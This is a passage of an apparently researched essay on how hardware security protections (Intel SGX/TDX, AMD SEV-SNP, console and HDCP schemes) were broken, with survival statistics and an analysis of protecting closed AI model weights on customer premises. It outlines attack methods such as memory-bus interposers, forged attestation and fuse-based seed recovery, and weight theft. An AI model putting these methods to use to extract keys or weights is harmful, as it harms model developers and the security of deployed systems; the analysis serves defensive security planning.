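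Suppose a program handles a secret number one digit at a time and writes each digit, from 0 to 3, to address 70. The watcher first has the program process digits the watcher has chosen and records what crosses the connection.

| Value written to address 70 | Ciphertext |
|---|---|
| 0 | K4 |
| 1 | 9T |
| 2 | B1 |
| 3 | 6M |

The program then processes the secret number, and the watcher sees B1, 6M, B1, 9T. Using the dictionary, the watcher reads the secret digits as 2, 3, 2, 1 without the encryption key. Another address would need its own dictionary, because the address is part of the encryption calculation. If the processor also mixed in a counter that changed at every write, the digit 2 would look different each time and the dictionary would be useless.

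The method works only on data with few possible values. A block is 16 bytes long, so a block of model weights can have far too many values to list. Cryptographic programs are easier targets because they often process a secret number a few bits at a time, fetching one of a small set of precomputed results for each piece.

Intel's attestation software uses ECDSA, the signature method that failed on the PlayStation 3 because Sony exposed the random number *m*. Someone watching a server's memory traffic can read *m* while the chip signs a statement, and the same formula, k = (mS − e) / R, then gives the private key. Chuang and colleagues report extracting an Intel key this way from a single signing operation.

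Model weights may not be entirely safe from direct observation either. Unmitigated Risk's timeline lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted weights from patterns in ciphertext.

### Three attacks on the memory connection

TEE researchers had worried about owners before. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019) tapped the address lines between an SGX processor and its memory to see which locations an enclave used. One of the two kinds of likely attacker they named was an end user trying to extract licences or other protected content from their own computer. They accepted that the cost might deter the general public but thought a strongly motivated attacker could manage it. According to Chuang and colleagues, the equipment price cited in the 2019 paper was about $170,000.

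In 2025 researchers published three much cheaper attacks.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory generation | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the current one |
| What the interposer does | Redirects memory accesses | Only listens | Only listens |
| Reported cost | About $50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| What the attackers gained on Intel servers | Reading and writing of SGX-protected memory | The SGX attestation key | The key behind both SGX and TDX attestation |

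Cost figures for the two DDR4 attacks come from Keysight (2025), a test-equipment maker that gives a range of $50 to $1,000, and from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The WireTap team, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, slowed the memory so that second-hand equipment could keep up with it. The team extracted the attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

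Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, exploits the missing checks on altered and replayed data. Its interposer makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address the processor does not guard. An earlier attack, BadRAM, did this by making the memory module report twice its real size. AMD responded with a start-up check for duplicate addresses. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* points out that Battering RAM gets past such checks because its interposer starts redirecting addresses only after start-up.

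In TEE.fail, the WireTap researchers covered newer servers. They built the interposer with tweezers, simple soldering irons and parts from online second-hand markets, and recorded the traffic with old analysers not designed for this memory.

The researchers also had to control the operating system. Intel requires at least eight memory modules, with two channels each, before it allows TDX or SGX to run, and the equipment could monitor only one of the sixteen channels. So the researchers worked out how the processor spreads addresses across the modules, then changed the kernel so that the data they wanted was stored on the module they were monitoring. They also made the processor write this data to memory instead of keeping it in its cache, and paused the enclave at suitable moments. A technician who briefly gets into a cloud data centre may not control the operating system, but a customer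 who runs the server on its own premises controls both the hardware and the software.

SGX and TDX both depend on an Intel enclave that certifies each server's attestation keys. Chuang and colleagues extracted this enclave's key, which let them certify their own attestation keys and sign any statement they liked. Intel rated the server they used as fully up to date, so an AI developer that accepted only fully updated servers would still have accepted it. In the Blu-ray attack, by contrast, CyberLink could have rejected the machine because it was outdated.

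The same equipment worked on AMD's Zen 5 server chips. AMD had added a feature that stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted form of a virtual machine's memory, but an interposer reads it from the wires. The researchers recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, running inside an SEV-SNP virtual machine. TEE.fail does not report extracting AMD's attestation key, although Unmitigated Risk's timeline says it did.

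Intel told the researchers that an update could not change the memory encryption in current processors. TEE.fail therefore permanently breaks those processors wherever an attacker can reach the memory. Extra protection for Intel's own enclaves would not be enough, because the team also attacked Secret Network again and read a server's private key directly from the network's enclave, without using Intel's keys. That private key led to the master key that all the network's servers shared.

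### A GPU statement from another computer

Chuang and colleagues used the forged TDX statements to attack dstack, Phala Network's tool for running programs in TDX virtual machines with few changes. They could pass off a genuine statement from an Nvidia GPU in a different computer as their own. A notebook service and a language-model interface then passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

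The researchers did not have to break the GPU, whose statement was genuine. The processor's statement falsely identified the program that had checked the GPU. A developer who checked both statements and then released the key to its model weights would have sent the key to an unprotected machine, where the attacker could copy the weights from ordinary memory.

### AMD's security processor

A small security processor holds AMD's attestation key and creates the keys for each virtual machine. In 2019, Robert Buhren and colleagues showed that the attestation key in AMD's first server TEEs stayed the same across firmware versions. An attacker could install old, flawed firmware, extract the key and forge attestation statements for any later version. AMD designed SEV-SNP to use a different key for each firmware version.

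In 2021 Buhren and another group of colleagues published *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, which describes an attack on the security processor using voltage glitching, the method Gaasedelen later used on the Xbox One's AMD chip. According to Shen and Qin's *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Buhren's group sent false commands over the connection that controls the processor's voltage. The boot ROM then skipped its signature check and loaded the attackers' firmware, which carried the highest possible version number. This exposed the secrets behind the attestation keys on AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 3 processors.

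Attackers normally have to open the server to do that. In 2026, Shen and Qin obtained the same secret with software alone on an EPYC 7413, a Milan-generation server chip. They needed full control of the host and the ability to rewrite the firmware in the motherboard's flash chip. They rewrote it through the board's remote-management controller.

Shen and Qin began with a flaw in how the boot ROM decrypts firmware. AMD had mentioned it in a 2021 security bulletin without technical details, and they worked out how to use it to run their own code on the security processor. That code could not read the fuses that store the root seed, the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys, but AMD had not properly blocked it from writing to them.

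A blown fuse stands for 1 and an intact fuse for 0, and nobody can restore a blown one. The attacker blows one fuse and restarts the server. The attestation key changes only if the fuse was intact, so a changed key means the original bit was 0 and an unchanged key means it was 1. With a four-bit seed, the results "changed, same, same, changed" would mean that the seed was 0110. The attacker repeats this for all 256 bits of the real seed. This blows every fuse and so destroys the chip's own seed, but the attacker has a copy and can use it to sign statements as that chip on any computer.

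### Why the seed defeats later updates

Software flaws in SEV-SNP have been common. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* lists one that let attackers undo a virtual machine's recent changes to memory and another that let them load their own microcode, the low-level code inside the processor. AMD fixed both with updates and raised the version numbers so that a remote party could refuse servers without the fixes. This works only if a server running an old version can't sign as if it were running a new one.

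AMD tried to ensure this with a hash, a calculation that nobody can practically reverse. In simplified form, with three versions and H as the hash, the keys are

key for version 3 = H(root seed)

key for version 2 = H(key for version 3)

key for version 1 = H(key for version 2).

An attacker who breaks firmware version 1 learns its key but can't reverse the hash to get the key for version 2 or 3. AMD designed the scheme so that newer firmware can calculate the older keys.

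Anyone who has the root seed at the top of this chain can calculate all the keys. The real design has room for 256 version numbers, so the seed already determines the keys for updates that AMD has not written yet. An attacker with the seed can keep running the flawed firmware and claim to have installed the latest version.

AMD told Shen and Qin in April 2026 that one of its experts saw no need for action, because the attack depended on a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. The boot ROM cannot be changed, so owners could still load the old firmware, and AMD relied on the versioned keys to expose those who did. AMD's reasoning overlooks that the new attack defeats those keys. A developer can still refuse the whole Milan generation, but this would also turn away honest customers who own one.

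Shen and Qin demonstrated the complete attack only on Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP, and did not claim that it works on later chips. They proposed that future designs block writes to the fuses and remove the option to add a custom signing key, which gave them another way to reach the seed.

### What the makers promised

Intel and AMD don't dispute the interposer results. In a notice on WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said that its server memory encryption only partly protects confidentiality against an attacker with physical access, and doesn't protect against altered or replayed data. Intel noted that it had said so in 2021, and declined to issue a CVE, the standard identifier for a security flaw. It added that some newer Xeon processors have an optional integrity mode that helps against attacks like Battering RAM. In *TEE.fail* (2025), published on 28 October, Intel kept physical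 attacks out of scope. AMD announced the same day, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), that it planned no mitigation because it also considers physical attacks out of scope.

This position is consistent with what the chips were designed to do, though Asad and colleagues note that AMD's check for duplicate memory addresses has narrowed the exclusion slightly. The exclusion doesn't cover the software-only attack on Milan, because SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand an operator with complete control of the host's software.

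Customers could easily have thought that these chips protected against physical attacks. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), a copy of an Ars Technica article, collects examples of companies that contradicted the exclusion of such attacks or didn't mention it. Microsoft's marketing discussed the protections at length but left out the exclusion. Anthropic wrote that an enclave for private chats "includes protections against physical attacks". Meta described protection against anyone "with physical access to the hardware". Cloudflare said that memory encryption would protect the data on a stolen server. That data is easier to protect than data on a running server, because a server loses its memory keys when it loses power.

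Researchers made similar claims. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), which measures how much the GPU mode slows down language models, defines a TEE as preventing access even by "the physical hardware owner". Some blockchain projects depended on this protection. Chuang and colleagues explain that these networks let anyone with a valid attestation join from anywhere, and that the projects often dismissed physical attacks as needing a laboratory and expensive equipment.

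### Guarded buildings

For most users of a public cloud, the makers' exclusion of physical attacks is reasonable. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, points out that a random attacker can't walk into a Google data centre and fit interposers, and that Amazon and Microsoft run comparable buildings. But it also puts the TEE.fail attack at $1,000 and 15 minutes once somebody is inside, so the protection depends on keeping out everyone who might do it, including employees.

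Since the TEE.fail disclosure, several blockchain projects have been adding checks on where a server is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to assure users that their virtual machine is running in a data centre. Chuang and colleagues also describe a stricter option of approving individual processors known to be in secure buildings and withholding secrets from all others. Intel suggests a similar approach, in which the owner of a group of servers identifies its own processors.

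A user can learn from these checks whether a trustworthy company has custody of the server. An AI developer with a model on customer premises already knows that the customer has custody. A list of approved processors could still stop the customer from using a key stolen from another machine, but not from fitting an interposer to an approved processor.

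## How long the protections held

The table lists twelve of the protections described so far in order of launch, with the number of years each one lasted in brackets. Some dates are approximate. Hackers had published a PlayStation 4 exploit by 2017 and may have done so earlier, so four years is an upper limit. The count for HDCP 2 starts in April 2009, when its specification was already online. Researchers published the glitching attack on AMD's Milan chips in 2021, the same year the chips launched, which counts here as half a year.

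| Protection | Launch | Public break (years) | Permanent break (years) | What the public break took | Could the maker repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDCP 1 | February 2000 | September 2010 (10.6) | Same | About 45 graphics cards, by the hackers' account | No |
| Xbox | November 2001 | May 2002 (0.5) | Same | A $50 circuit board and three weeks | No |
| Xbox 360 | November 2005 | Early 2007 (1.3) | August 2011 (5.8) | A software flaw | Yes |
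| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | January 2010 (3.2) | December 2010 (4.1) | Five weeks and an electrical pulse | Partly, by removing Linux |
| HDCP 2 | April 2009 | August 2012 (3.3) | Unclear | A flaw in the protocol | In new devices |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | July 2024 (10.7) | March 2026 (12.3), first model only | A software flaw | Yes |
| PlayStation 4 | November 2013 | By 2017 (at most 4) | None known | Software flaws | Yes |
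| Widevine L1 on the Nexus 6 | Late 2014 | May 2016 (1.5) | Unclear | A software flaw | Yes, but the old program still loaded |
| Intel SGX | 2015 | 2018 (3) | 2025 (10), server chips | A side channel | Yes, on updated machines |
| PlayStation 5 | November 2020 | October 2022 (1.9) | None confirmed | Software flaws | Yes |
| Xbox Series X and S | November 2020 | July 2024 (3.7) | None known | A software flaw | Yes |
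| AMD SEV-SNP on Milan chips | 2021 | 2021 (0.5) | Same | Glitching an opened server | No |

The table leaves out Widevine L3 because Google has replaced its software several times, so it has no single launch date. It also leaves out Intel's TDX because TDX attestation depends on the same enclave as SGX, so a separate row would count one failure twice.

### The Xbox Series consoles

Whether the Xbox Series X and S count as broken depends on the definition. Packet Storm's *CVE-2024-30088* (2024), which records the Collateral Damage exploit and its date, lists them as targets alongside the Xbox One. The flaw was in the Windows kernel, which the consoles' app environment evidently shares with PCs. On a strict reading, which counts this exploit as a break, the protection lasted 3.7 years, although owners gained little that developer mode did not already offer.

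The Xbox Series consoles have no known break if Collateral Damage is excluded. People discussing the Xbox One hack in March 2026 knew of none, so their protections had held for at least 5.3 years as far as those people knew. TweakTown reports that Gaasedelen's attack does not work on the Xbox One S or One X, which came out before the Series consoles. iGuides' *Xbox One впервые взломали* attributes the failure to a second check during start-up.

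Any claim that a device is unbroken needs a date. Steil's 2007 list of hacked devices marked the PlayStation 3 "not yet", but by 2010 he had to change the entry. Harrison and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the latest consoles had no known weaknesses to modchips, and Gaasedelen presented his hardware attack the following March.

### Counting a protection that has not failed

Leaving out an unbroken protection would bias the result towards early failure, and treating it as if it had failed on the day of counting would also be wrong. The usual solution is to count the years it has lasted without counting a failure. If Collateral Damage does not count as a break, the Series consoles add 5.3 years of exposure and no failure. To find the median, it is enough to know that their protection has lasted more than 5.3 years, as long as the median is lower than that.

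### The median and the yearly rate

The twelve protections lasted 0.5, 0.5, 1.3, 1.5, 1.9, 3, 3.2, 3.3, 3.7, 4, 10.6 and 10.7 years before a public break, with a median of 3.1 years.

The yearly rate is the number of breaks divided by the total years at risk, counting each product once regardless of unit sales. The twelve times add up to 44.2 years, so the rate is 12 / 44.2 = 0.27 breaks per year. If that rate is constant, an intact protection has about a 24% chance of failing in the next year.

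The failure rate was probably not constant. In the first five years after launch, ten protections failed in 32.9 product-years, a rate of 0.30 per product-year. The two that lasted longer both failed after another 11.3 product-years combined, a rate of 0.18. Protections that survive their early years may be better made, or fewer people may be attacking them by then, but two cases are too few to tell which.

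Twelve breaks are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. The products are not a random sample, but even if they were, chance alone would give the rate a 95% range of roughly 0.14 to 0.47.

### What changes with the definition

| What counts as a break | Breaks | Product-years | Yearly rate | Median in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the main table | 12 | 44.2 | 0.27 | 3.1 |
| Collateral Damage does not count, so the Xbox One fell in 2026 | 11 | 47.4 | 0.23 | 3.1 |
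| HDCP 1 fell in 2001 | 12 | 34.8 | 0.34 | 2.5 |
| Both changes | 11 | 38.0 | 0.29 | 2.5 |
| Permanent breaks only | 7 | 67.3 | 0.10 | 10 |

Dating the Xbox One's failure to 2026 instead of 2024 makes little difference, because it is one of the longest-lasting products either way. The choice of date matters more for HDCP. In 2001 Crosby and colleagues published a complete method for calculating the master key, but nobody published the key until 2010. The later date is appropriate for an ordinary owner, who could do nothing with the paper alone. For an attacker who had the means to open about forty devices, the protection failed in 2001, after 1.2 years.

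### Permanent breaks

Permanent breaks are much rarer. The last row of the table covers ten products, excluding HDCP 2 and the Nexus 6, whose repairs did not reliably reach devices already sold. Seven of the ten have failed permanently. The PlayStation 4, PlayStation 5 and Xbox Series have not, as far as is known, after 12.2, 6 and 5.3 years.

Ranking the products won't give a median, because nobody knows whether the PlayStation 5 will last longer than SGX did. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, takes the failures in order and calculates the share of the remaining products that survived each one. Two of the ten products failed at 0.5 years, which leaves 80%. One of the remaining eight failed at 4.1 years, which leaves 70%. The Xbox Series drops out of the count at 5.3 years, and one of the remaining six failed at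 5.8, which leaves 58%. The PlayStation 5 drops out at 6 years, and one of the remaining four failed at 10, which leaves 44%. The median is 10 years, because that is when the share first falls below half.

The 10-year median depends heavily on the start date used for SGX, because the permanent break affected server chips much newer than SGX itself. Intel introduced the weaker memory encryption on servers in 2021. If we count from then, SGX lasted 4.5 years and the median falls to 5.8 years, but the yearly rate rises only from 0.10 to 0.11.

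The PlayStation 5 is another doubtful case because of leaked boot ROM keys, which Notebookcheck says were published on 31 December 2025. If the keys are genuine and count as a protected secret, the console's security was permanently broken after 5.1 years, and the rate becomes 0.12.

Console makers became better at recovering from breaks, but not much better at preventing them. Among all twelve protections, the seven launched from 2013 on lasted a median of 3 years before a public break, and the five older ones lasted 3.2. But the Xbox, Xbox 360 and PlayStation 3 all suffered permanent breaks within six years, while the only confirmed permanent break on the four later consoles took more than twelve.

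The Xbox 360 shows how long a repair can last. Microsoft fixed the 2007 hypervisor bug, and no other software exploit for the hypervisor appeared until 2025. Grimdoomer, the researcher who found the 2025 exploit, says in icode4.coffee's *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2* that he had previously spent a lot of time searching without finding anything significant. In October 2026 he released Peer Pressure, a software modification that stays in place when the console restarts. According to Rob (2026), in *How the Peer Pressure softmod broke the Xbox 360 after 20 years*, it uses delays in the mechanical hard drive to get past the hypervisor. However, the 2011 glitch had left few people with a reason to look for such a flaw.

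### Earlier comparisons

The median time to hack in Steil's 2010 list, in *Playstation 3 Hacking*, is three and a half months, about a tenth of the figure here. It covers the twelve of his thirteen devices with a known time. The difference comes mostly from the choice of devices. His list includes the iPod, iPhone, iPad and Apple TV, which hackers opened in anything from a day to under a year, and none of the server chips or later consoles. Differences in dates matter less. For the three products in both lists, Steil gives 4 months for the Xbox, 12 for the Xbox 360 and 4 years for the PlayStation 3, compared with 6 months, about 15 months and 3.2 years here. GamesIndustry.biz also wrote that hackers cracked the Xbox 360 within a year and the Wii within a month, but it may have used the same information.

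The main table leaves out two Nintendo consoles, so they offer a small test of its figures. The Switch came out in 2017, and *Methodically Defeating Nintendo Switch Security* (2019) describes running code at the level of its boot ROM, so its protection lasted at most about two years. The Switch 2 came out in June 2025, and Mirchandani (2026), in *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do*, reported a jailbreak in October 2026, after 1.4 years. Adding both consoles brings the total to 14 breaks in 47.6 product-years, raises the yearly rate from 0.27 to 0.29, and lowers the median from 3.1 years to 2.5.

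Copy protection for PC games provides a much larger dataset. Publishers add Denuvo software to games to prevent copying, and it has to run on a computer that the player fully controls. KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* describes a study by William Volckmann of 86 Denuvo games released between September 2014 and the end of 2022. PC Gamer's *Denuvo DRM cracks seem to be happening faster and faster* gives crack times for 2018 and 2019 that range from the day of release to 64 days. All twelve protections in the main table lasted longer than 64 days, and most had some help from hardware or from a service that could refuse a compromised device.

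### What went with longer survival

Four features might explain why some protections lasted longer. Twelve products are too few to separate the features' effects, especially as the Xbox One had nearly all four, but they can show whether protections with a given feature consistently lasted long.

**Secrets that differ per device.** The first Xbox had one key for all consoles and fell in six months, while the Xbox 360 and PlayStation 3 had device keys and lasted longer. The Wii also had per-console keys, according to the comparison of protections by bushing and colleagues, but Steil reports that it lasted one month. AMD's Milan chips each had their own secret seed and fell in their first year. Device keys mainly limit how many devices one stolen key opens.

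**Secrets that the maker can replace.** Microsoft changed the Xbox One's software keys with every version, and the console's protection held for more than ten years. Nobody could replace HDCP's master key, yet it lasted about as long. SGX's attestation keys were replaceable, but SGX was broken after three years. Replacing keys cannot prevent a first break, but it can keep the break from becoming permanent. Sony could have recovered from much of the damage to the PlayStation 3's security if the consoles had accepted a new key in place of the old one.

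**Little code that cannot be updated.** The Xbox One's only unchangeable software was its boot ROM, which resisted attack for twelve years. The PlayStation 3 also had fixed loaders outside the boot ROM, and one of them made its signing-key leak permanent. But the first Xbox had just 512 bytes of fixed code, compared with the Xbox One's 19 KB, and was still broken in six months. The Switch is another exception. Several researchers glitched its Nvidia chip to read the boot ROM, according to *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, and neither Nvidia nor Nintendo could repair the flaws found there. Even then, *Methodically Defeating Nintendo Switch Security* reports that more work remained, because Nintendo had rebuilt the chain of trust.

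The length of the fixed code seems to matter less than what the code has to do and how well its designers anticipated faults. The attack on the Xbox One needed two faults in one start-up, and Jacobs, in *Hacker unveils exploit that cracks the "unbreakable" Xbox One*, reports that Gaasedelen built his own instruments to time them. iGuides puts the success rate at about one start in a million, a hundred times lower than the odds reported elsewhere, perhaps because that figure includes the search for the right timing.

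**Weak motive.** HDCP fits this explanation well. Pirates could copy films more easily from discs, and nine years passed between the 2001 paper and the publication of the key. The Xbox One also fits, since many of its games were available on PC. The Milan chips do not fit, because researchers broke them within a year even though there was no market of owners who wanted to open them. An attack on a server chip was worth publishing. The Denuvo study also gives little support to the idea that popularity decides the timing, since a game's price and ratings did not predict how soon hackers cracked it, according to heise online's *Games*. That study compares games with the same kind of protection, though, and the interest in *Grand Theft Auto VI* clearly led hackers to work on the PlayStation 5.

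None of the four features was consistently linked to a late first break. Motive is the best of the four explanations for how long HDCP held, but on the Xbox One nobody can separate its effect from that of the design. The first three features had a clearer effect on what happened after a break, including how many devices it opened and whether the maker could repair them.

### What the figures leave out

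This sample of twelve protections probably overstates how often protections fail in general. Most are well documented because somebody broke them in an interesting way and gave a talk about it. Protections that nobody attacked, or that outlasted their products, are rarely documented as well. The sample is more representative of products that skilled people wanted to open.

The products are also less independent than the calculation assumes. The Xbox One and PlayStation 4 use chips from the same supplier, segher worked on both the HDCP and PlayStation 3 breaks, and a method that succeeds on one chip often gives researchers a start on the next. The twelve cases therefore provide less information than independent ones would, and the true uncertainty is wider than the range given above.

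Some protections failed earlier than the published lifetimes suggest, because the people who broke them kept the break private. Andy Nguyen had used a PlayStation 5 hypervisor flaw for some time before anyone reported it to Sony. Each published lifetime is therefore an upper bound on how long the protection held against everyone, and a well-funded attacker may have broken it years earlier.

Makers measure success differently. Tony Chen's *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* judges a console by whether players could pirate games or cheat. By that standard the Xbox 360 failed in 2006, when altered disc drives began to accept copies, although its public break came the following year. The Xbox One passed, because no piracy had appeared by the time Microsoft released its successor in 2020. Game publishers need protection for even less time. Volckmann found that a crack in the first twelve weeks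 reduced revenue by 15% on average, with a median of 20%, heise online reports. Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* reports that later cracks cost almost nothing. Three months of protection is therefore enough for a publisher, but not for somebody who must keep a secret for years.

Finally, people did nearly all the work behind these dates without AI systems that could write and test exploits. Mirchandani reports that the Switch 2 hackers had help from OpenAI's Codex, though the result was not a one-click hack and still had limitations. Jordy and another researcher had also used language models to find the PlayStation 5 hypervisor flaw that Sony paid for. If such tools make flaws much easier to find, a rate based on 2000 to 2026 will be too low for products launched now. Makers can use the same tools to find flaws before shipping,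 but this helps only with code they can still change.

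## What the record predicts for model weights on customer premises

Some organisations must keep sensitive data in their own buildings, so they can't send it to a model that runs only in its developer's cloud. They could already install an open-weight model, which its developer lets anyone download. In 2026 they could also get closed models for their own sites, under arrangements much like the one for 4K Blu-ray discs on PCs.

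### Two ways to install a closed model

Nvidia publishes a blueprint, or reference architecture, for running a developer's model on servers the customer controls. The developer delivers encrypted weights, which the customer stores on its own disks. Prompts and answers stay on site, where the developer can't see them. Nvidia argues that a cloud service protects only the developer's model, open weights protect only the customer's data, and its design protects both.

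Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how the server gets the key to the weights. A program inside a protected virtual machine sends signed statements from the processor and the GPU to a key broker, a service outside that machine. A verification service compares the statements with the fingerprints of approved hardware and software, and can pass parts of the check to Nvidia or Intel. If they match, the broker releases the key and the virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory.

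According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, this exchange typically happens once, at start-up. With the protection on, Nvidia measured up to 98% of unprotected speed, and the design can cover eight linked GPUs.

The following table, based on Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, shows how the design divides control.

| Party | What it controls | What it must not get |
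|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The weights, the approved software and the conditions for releasing the key | The customer's infrastructure, stored data and operating logs |
| Customer | Who may use the model, what data goes in and what the logs keep | Unencrypted weights and their keys |
| Platform operator | The physical servers, firmware, storage and network | Unencrypted weights, keys and decrypted memory |
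| Key-release authority | The reference fingerprints and the release rules | Control of the servers, by default |

On customer premises, the customer often operates the platform too, so the party with a reason to copy the weights also controls the machines.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a different arrangement called AI Factories. AWS installs and operates the servers, and the customer supplies the space and power. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026), dated 2 December, announced that Anthropic's Claude models could run this way inside customers' data centres for the first time. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models are becoming available this way too. The servers stay connected to AWS's cloud for management, and installation normally takes three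 to six months once the site is ready.

It is unclear whether anyone was using Claude on-premises at launch. Wheatley's *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (2026) reports that the Turkish bank Akbank already was, but Amazon lists Akbank only among organisations "looking to bring Claude on-premises". Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026) reports that the Brazilian oil company Petrobras was still exploring the idea.

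Amazon says its Nitro v7 hardware gives "Zero Operator Access" to the AI chips. Infobae cites a TechCrunch report that this was one reason Anthropic let Claude run outside its usual environments. The phrase describes what the servers' operators can access. Keeping the weights from the building's owner is a separate problem, because the owner can physically reach the servers without operating them.

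### What the protection does not cover

Nvidia's design is meant to stop an administrator from reading the virtual machine's memory, copying unencrypted weights from a disk or attaching debugging tools. Its threat model excludes side channels, physical attacks, a compromised administrator at the key-release service and faulty software inside the virtual machine.

Someone who read only some of Nvidia's pages could miss that the design does not protect against physical attack. Nvidia promises in the architecture's introduction that the developer "retains exclusive control of model weights" on the customer's site, which is true only if the customer does not tamper with the hardware. The page on key release lists four kinds of risk that the design does not cover, but it omits physical attack.

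Anthropic had considered this kind of installation well before the AWS offer. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, lists customer premises among the places where a developer could use a TEE to run a model without sharing it. The weights have to be decrypted somewhere, because computing on encrypted data is not yet practical for models this large.

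The paper assumes that an attacker controls everything outside the TEE. It also requires the service provider to guarantee that nobody has extracted the chip's signing key. It is reasonable to ask this of a cloud company, but the paper also counts on-premises operators as service providers. When a customer runs the servers, the guarantee may come from the very party the developer is worried about. Four months after the paper, TEE.fail showed that such a party could extract the key with equipment costing under $1,000.

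Pattern Labs and Anthropic also summarise the security levels that RAND, an American research organisation, defined in its report on securing model weights. There are five. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are for systems that have to withstand attackers ranging from leading cyber-capable institutions and state-sponsored groups to the most capable nations, and RAND recommends them for models with dangerous capabilities. At those levels it strongly recommends confidential computing where available, on three conditions:

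- The TEE includes protection against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights originates in the TEE and stays there.
- Reviewers have audited and signed the code inside the TEE, and it uses the weights only for running the model.

The server chips on sale do not meet the physical-attack condition, because Intel, AMD and Nvidia all exclude such attacks from their threat models. A developer that wants SL4 protection on customer premises would therefore need something around the chip, such as a guarded room. The condition that the key stay inside the TEE is also awkward on customer premises. It protects the key from the developer's own staff and from a hacked cloud account, but it leaves the key permanently in a machine that the customer can open.

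### Where the comparison with films is exact

A company that limits outgoing traffic from its own data centre slows model theft, because weights are large. Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that today's largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. At one byte each, a trillion parameters take up a terabyte, so a thief who could smuggle out only 10 gigabytes a day would need 100 days to steal them.

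This defence is useless on customer premises, since the customer already has the encrypted file and lacks only the key. The key is typically 32 bytes long, short enough to send in a text message. Someone who owns a Blu-ray disc likewise has the encrypted film and lacks only the key.

An attacker who forges an attestation can get the key, as happened when CyberLink's server sent disc keys to a program that falsely claimed to be running in an SGX enclave. Developers have since made the exchange stricter. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes Weight Custody Manifest, a standard from the company OPAQUE that lets a developer set the conditions for decrypting its weights. The broker starts each exchange with a new challenge, so an attacker can't replay an old attestation from a genuine machine. But an attacker with the attestation key can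 sign a new attestation that answers the challenge. Help Net Security notes that a valid signature looks the same whether the chip or a thief produced it, and that OPAQUE acknowledges the research on physical attacks.

The public tests of the standard do not cover this either. All 91 use artificial certificates and skip the GPU's cryptographic check, so they test only the logic of the exchange. OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds, but neither cloud company was trying to steal the model.

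The standard also lets a developer revoke access later, but as with streamed films, this doesn't affect a copy that somebody has already decrypted. The developer can still withhold its next model, which hurts a customer who wants to stay up to date but not someone who wanted only this one.

### Why weights attract stronger attackers

Microsoft tried to make an attack on the Xbox One cost more than $600, the price of ten games, because a player gained little more than free games. Someone who steals model weights can use the copy in place of a commercial service, remove its safeguards, and run it unmonitored. The thief can also spread the cost of the attack over all later use of the copy, whereas a console owner benefits only on the console attacked.

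Attackers may therefore include governments. The console record contains little evidence about them, because almost all the attackers in it were hobbyists, modchip sellers or academics. It shows what such people achieved with little money, so it is better evidence of how easy an attack can be than of how hard it is to stop a state.

Console hackers also usually wanted credit or customers, so their hacks became public and the maker learned what to fix. A company or government that copies a model gains nothing by announcing it, so the developer might keep releasing keys to the same vulnerable kind of server for years.

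The thief also needs only one success, so an attack on weights can fail for months and still succeed completely.

### Why weights are easier to protect in some ways

Unlike a console maker, which sells to millions of strangers, an AI developer can choose its customers, refuse those with poor records, name them in contracts and visit their sites. A customer who gets caught can lose its supplier, damage its reputation and be held liable in court. Biddle and colleagues excluded this kind of market from their argument about widely distributed goods.

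Inspections can miss the attack, though, because it can be brief. If inspectors visit on twelve random days a year, an interposer that stays in a server for a week has about a 21% chance of being there during a visit, and one that stays for a single day has about a 3% chance. WireTap extracted its key within 45 minutes, after much longer preparation. Inspectors would do better to look for signs of that preparation, or to check seals that a visitor can't replace.

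Fitting the interposer also leaves some evidence, because someone normally has to switch a server off to change its memory modules, and the server then has to request the key again. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key service and, for particularly risky models, keeping the service offline until a server needs it. A developer could then ask why a server restarted. This won't catch a customer who fitted the interposer before the server first started, unless the developer or its supplier installed the machine.

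There is also no crowd of hobbyists who want to run free software on these servers. This protects the weights less than it might, because academics attack server chips anyway and publish their methods. The customer's engineers don't have to discover an attack, but they do need the skill to repeat one. The customer also needs somewhere to run the copy, and a large model takes a rack of expensive processors, whereas a copied film plays on any laptop.

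Finally, a model loses commercial value as competitors release better ones and open-weight models catch up, while a film keeps some of its value for decades. Protection that lasts eighteen months may therefore be worth paying for even if it then fails completely.

### The chance that one of twenty sites fails

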